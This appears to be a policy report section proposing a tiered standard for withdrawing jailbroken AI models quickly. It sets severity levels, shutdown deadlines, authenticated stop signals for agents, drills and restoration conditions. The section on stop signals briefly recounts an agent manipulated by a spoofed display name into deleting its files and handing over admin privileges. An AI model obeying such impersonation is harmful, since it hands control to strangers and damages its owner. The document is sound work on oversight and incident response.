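These proposals supply most of what a standard needs. The main additions are deadlines and a procedure for agents. In the table, the idea of severity levels comes from the loss-of-control paper, the House bill and Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreaks, and the special treatment of safety-critical customers comes from O'Brien and colleagues. All the times are inferred from the notice calculation, and providers would need to adjust them after testing.

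| Level | Typical case | Latest time to act | Ordinary customers and their agents | Safety-critical customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A jailbreak gives attackers nothing they can't get elsewhere | Start a repair within 24 hours | Keep the model | Keep the model |
| 2 | The danger may be real, but a filter stops most of it | Block the dangerous use within 1 hour | Keep the rest of the model, with 4 to 24 hours' notice of any withdrawal | Keep access for approved tasks |
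| 3 | Harm is growing and the filter stops only about half of it | Block the dangerous use within 15 minutes | Get 15 minutes to save and stop, then lose access | Get up to 4 hours to switch to a fallback |
| 4 | Mass or irreversible harm is likely, or the model is acting dangerously and nobody knows why | Cut off all access immediately | Get no notice | Lose access too, but get the first calls |

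A provider could evade these deadlines by taking a long time to decide how serious a report is. For example, Anthropic's promise to act fast on the worst jailbreaks applies only once it has confirmed their severity. The standard should therefore require the provider to choose a level within 30 minutes of a credible report (this limit is also an inference) and to choose the higher level when in doubt.

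**Blocking the dangerous use** comes first at levels 2 and 3 because it reduces r, which lets the provider give customers more time. The House bill similarly includes the power to suspend a particular "use pattern". A precise filter takes too long to build during an emergency. Anthropic announced its new classifier for Amazon's technique 18 days after the June order. A provider that wants to act within an hour needs to have a broad filter ready, such as one that sends every request about cybersecurity to an older model. This would annoy many legitimate users, but they could still use the model for everything else.

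**Letting agents save and stop.** Perez compares stopping AI agents with shutting down a chemical plant, where an abrupt halt can cause the release of gas that it was meant to prevent. Trained operators bring the plant down in a fixed order. Safety standards for machinery also distinguish between cutting the power immediately and bringing the machine to a controlled stop before cutting it. An agent that has paid a refund but not yet recorded the payment needs the second kind of stop. A suitable sequence, inferred from this comparison and from how agents work, would be:

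1. The provider's servers send a signal that means "withdrawal", with a deadline, so that the customer's software doesn't mistake it for an outage and keep retrying.
2. The customer's harness starts no new tasks and sends no new payments or messages.
3. It finishes or reverses the action in progress.
4. It saves the full record outside the provider's service, with a list of what the agent has completed and what is still pending.
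5. The servers stop accepting requests.

The harness can save the record without another answer from the model, so at level 4 it can still carry out the fourth step after access has ended, although it may have to leave the current action for a person to check. Accounts that the provider suspects of misuse should lose access immediately at every level.

The signal has to be hard to forge. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator privileges because a stranger had changed their display name to match the owner's. The signal should therefore come through the provider's authenticated connection, and the harness should act on it without first prompting the model for a decision. Customers can also make a sudden stop less damaging. Perez suggests holding some transfers before they become final and keeping deleted files recoverable, so that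 a person has time to correct the agent's last few actions.

**Sending notices in stages.** O'Brien and colleagues propose that the provider keep customer data that lets it notify people in order of urgency. The provider would first contact safety-critical customers directly to explain the problem and their options for a replacement, and then contact other businesses. An email and a public announcement may be enough for individual subscribers. The standard would add a deadline for the first message, a second message when access ends, and an update at least once a day until access returns. These additions are inferences, based partly on financial rules for reporting incidents in stages. At level 4, the provider should send the first message at the same time as it cuts off access.

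Before reporting that the model is offline, the provider must also check that every reseller has stopped serving it. The direct line to cloud operators would help with this.

### What has to be ready beforehand

The provider needs a register of safety-critical customers, an idea that also comes from O'Brien and colleagues. The details below are inferences. Each entry should list a contact who answers at night, the task that depends on the model, the fallback, and how long the customer can manage without the model or the fallback. Resellers should have to supply the same information about their own customers. The register should admit only customers for whom losing the model could endanger life or an essential service within hours, because otherwise every large customer would ask to join.

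No organisation should stay on the register without a tested fallback. The testing requirement comes from finance's rules on exit plans, and Perez proposes a realistic target. Hospitals, banks and utilities would have to maintain a defined minimum service, such as triaging patients or authorising payments, during an AI-related interruption, but would not have to match their normal performance.

A fallback that runs but gives bad answers could be worse than none. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) therefore proposes that financial firms add correctness to their impact tolerances. A firm would regularly give its model questions with known answers and switch to the fallback if it got too many wrong. The firm could use the same test to check whether the fallback is good enough to take over.

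Someone must also have the authority to act. O'Brien and colleagues say that a response plan should cover what happens when senior managers can't be reached. They note that Amazon lets customer support staff pull a product from sale after reports of defects. Under the standard, each shift would have a named duty officer and a deputy, and either could order any level of shutdown without further approval. Only someone more senior could lower the level. These staffing and approval rules are inferences.

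People may not shut a model down even when they have the authority and a working switch. Airline pilots are supposed to abandon a landing if the approach is unstable, but according to a study that Perez cites, they do so in only about 3% of such cases. An engineer who has watched a model run smoothly for months could easily hesitate too.

Joint drills are the most practical remedy. *AI Security Priorities* calls for exercises, on paper and in operation, that test how providers coordinate with the businesses that use their models. The chip maker NVIDIA says in its safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, that it improves its readiness by practising for fast-moving emergencies. The Chinese preparedness paper proposes including computing providers and government agencies in the drills. It also recommends reviewing incidents without assigning blame, so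 that the people closest to them will be candid about their mistakes.

One live drill a year with each safety-critical customer would be a reasonable minimum, though no source sets that interval. The provider would switch the model off for that customer for an hour and measure how long the customer's agents took to stop, how long the fallback took to start and how many of the fallback's answers were wrong.

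Two accidents on one escalator near Boston suggest that reminding people of an emergency procedure can work. Perez recounts that in February 2026, a man was trapped at the bottom and riders walked past for more than 20 minutes without pressing the stop button. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign about the buttons, and when the escalator trapped another rider in July, someone pressed the button within about two minutes. The button was there both times, so the campaign may explain the faster response, though two accidents can't prove it.

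### Bringing the model back

Drug trials offer a useful model for restoring access. When participants in several COVID-19 trials fell ill in 2020, the companies paused the trials. O'Brien and colleagues describe a procedure in which an independent safety board investigates and may recommend restarting, restarting slowly with more testing, or staying stopped. Regulators then review the recommendation. The process can be cumbersome, and AstraZeneca needed approval in five countries to continue one trial. But it allows a partial restart, and the company doesn't make the decision alone.

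For an AI model, the conditions for return should be:

- The provider has fixed the cause, or can show that a filter reliably contains it.
- Outside testers have tried the original technique and variations on it.
- A named person who isn't responsible for sales has approved the return in writing.

The testing and the need for an approval process come from O'Brien and colleagues, but the restriction on who may approve is an inference. After a level 4 shutdown, an outside body should also have to approve.

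Testers should get the model back first, followed by safety-critical customers. Businesses and then the public should follow in batches, so that a remaining fault affects fewer people and the servers aren't overwhelmed. This order is largely inferred, with some support from June 2026, when named organisations got Mythos 5 back before the public got Fable 5. A customer whose fallback is working may prefer to switch back at a quiet hour, and should usually restart unfinished jobs, except those that have already sent payments or messages. After a false alarm, the provider can skip the early stages and let everyone back as fast as its servers allow.

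If a government orders the withdrawal, Perez would require the order to state its reasons, the conditions for resuming and who may certify that the company has met them. The order would expire after a short period unless officials showed again that it was necessary. The House bill gives the company less protection. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the request would go to the same official who issued the order and would fail if that official didn't reply within five days. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days.

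### The June case under this standard

On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's jailbreak was a level 1 problem, because weaker models could do everything in the report. But officials feared that someone could extend the technique, and on 11 or 12 June nobody had published a test that ruled this out, so a cautious duty officer would have chosen level 2.

At that level, Anthropic would have had an hour to block the dangerous use. It could probably have sent all of Fable 5's cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, since the system for switching models already existed. Testers would then have spent the weekend trying to extend the jailbreak. Customers would have kept Fable 5 for other work, and the Project Glasswing partners would have kept Mythos 5 unless officials had separate evidence against that model. If the tests had gone badly, Anthropic could have moved to level 3 and ended public access within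 the hour.

Forrester judged that few businesses had built Fable 5 into their products yet, so the calculation only weakly supports a long notice in this case. If a day's notice would have avoided $500,000 of disruption, the break-even probability is about 5%, using the harm and filter from the slow case. Someone who saw a 5% chance of a serious danger could reasonably have given the day's notice or withdrawn the model immediately. In June, staging would have helped mainly by keeping most of the model available, rather than by adding hours before a withdrawal. The notice would matter much more after a year of use.

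The standard could not have protected customers from the order Anthropic received, which took effect immediately and left the company no clear right to give foreign users even 15 minutes. For such orders to allow a staged shutdown, officials would have to write the stages into them. Still, users kept access for about four and a half hours after the letter arrived, and Anthropic could have used the last 15 minutes to tell agents to save and stop, without keeping the model online any longer.

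If the order had been set to expire every seven days, officials would have had to justify renewing it on 19 June and again on 26 June. They might well have renewed it, but they would have had to say what Anthropic still needed to fix. With published conditions, Fable 5 could plausibly have returned within days with a broad cybersecurity filter, which Anthropic could have refined while people used the model.

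### Attacks on exempt customers, costly drills and small providers

The most obvious weakness of the standard is that attackers may break into the accounts of customers who keep access, as the company in the rabies scenario feared. To estimate how much this matters with the notice formula, suppose that giving safety-critical customers four more hours avoids $3 million of disruption in the fast case. If 2% of the original misuse continues through their accounts, the extra harm is $1.6 million, and the exemption is worthwhile even if the danger is certain. If attackers take over enough accounts to continue 25% of it, the extra harm is $20 million, and the exemption is worthwhile only if the danger is less than 15% likely to be real.

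An exemption should therefore cover only the customer's approved task, run from machines the provider recognises, and should end automatically at the first sign of misuse. The time limit also means that an attacker who breaks into an account at level 3 has at most four hours to use it. There are no exemptions at level 4.

Drills take staff time, and running a fallback for an hour may lower the quality of a service. But a drill can cost much less than an unprepared withdrawal. If a yearly drill costs $100,000 and would save $1 million in an emergency, it pays for itself if an emergency happens at least once in ten years. A customer that expects withdrawals to be much rarer might reasonably drill less often, unless a failure could kill people. Providers could share some of their losses through a mutual insurance fund. O'Brien and colleagues mention the clubs in which shipowners pool large risks,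 but warn that such a fund would need rules against free riders.

Small providers have the best case for lighter rules. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one duty officer on shift around the clock takes at least five people working ordinary hours, plus deputies. A start-up with 20 employees can't easily spare them. The U.S. House of Representatives bill initially covers only companies that earn at least $500 million a year from the technology, and it tells officials to consider the burden on small businesses when they update that definition. Its penalties, up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, would ruin many smaller companies.

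A small company can run a dangerous model, so revenue is a poor measure of how much harm the model could do. Basic tools for stopping AI systems also seem to be missing fairly often. Perez had two language models classify about 1,400 recorded incidents of harm from AI. In 35 of the incidents involving agents, a stop would have been possible but nobody had provided for one. In 30 of those 35, the missing element was technical rather than legal.

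A sensible compromise would require every provider of a hosted model to have a tested cut-off, a signal for agents and a list of customers to call. A small provider could pay its cloud host to watch for emergencies and operate the cut-off at night, and could run its drills on paper in most years. If it couldn't meet even these requirements, it shouldn't sell the model for work that people's safety depends on.
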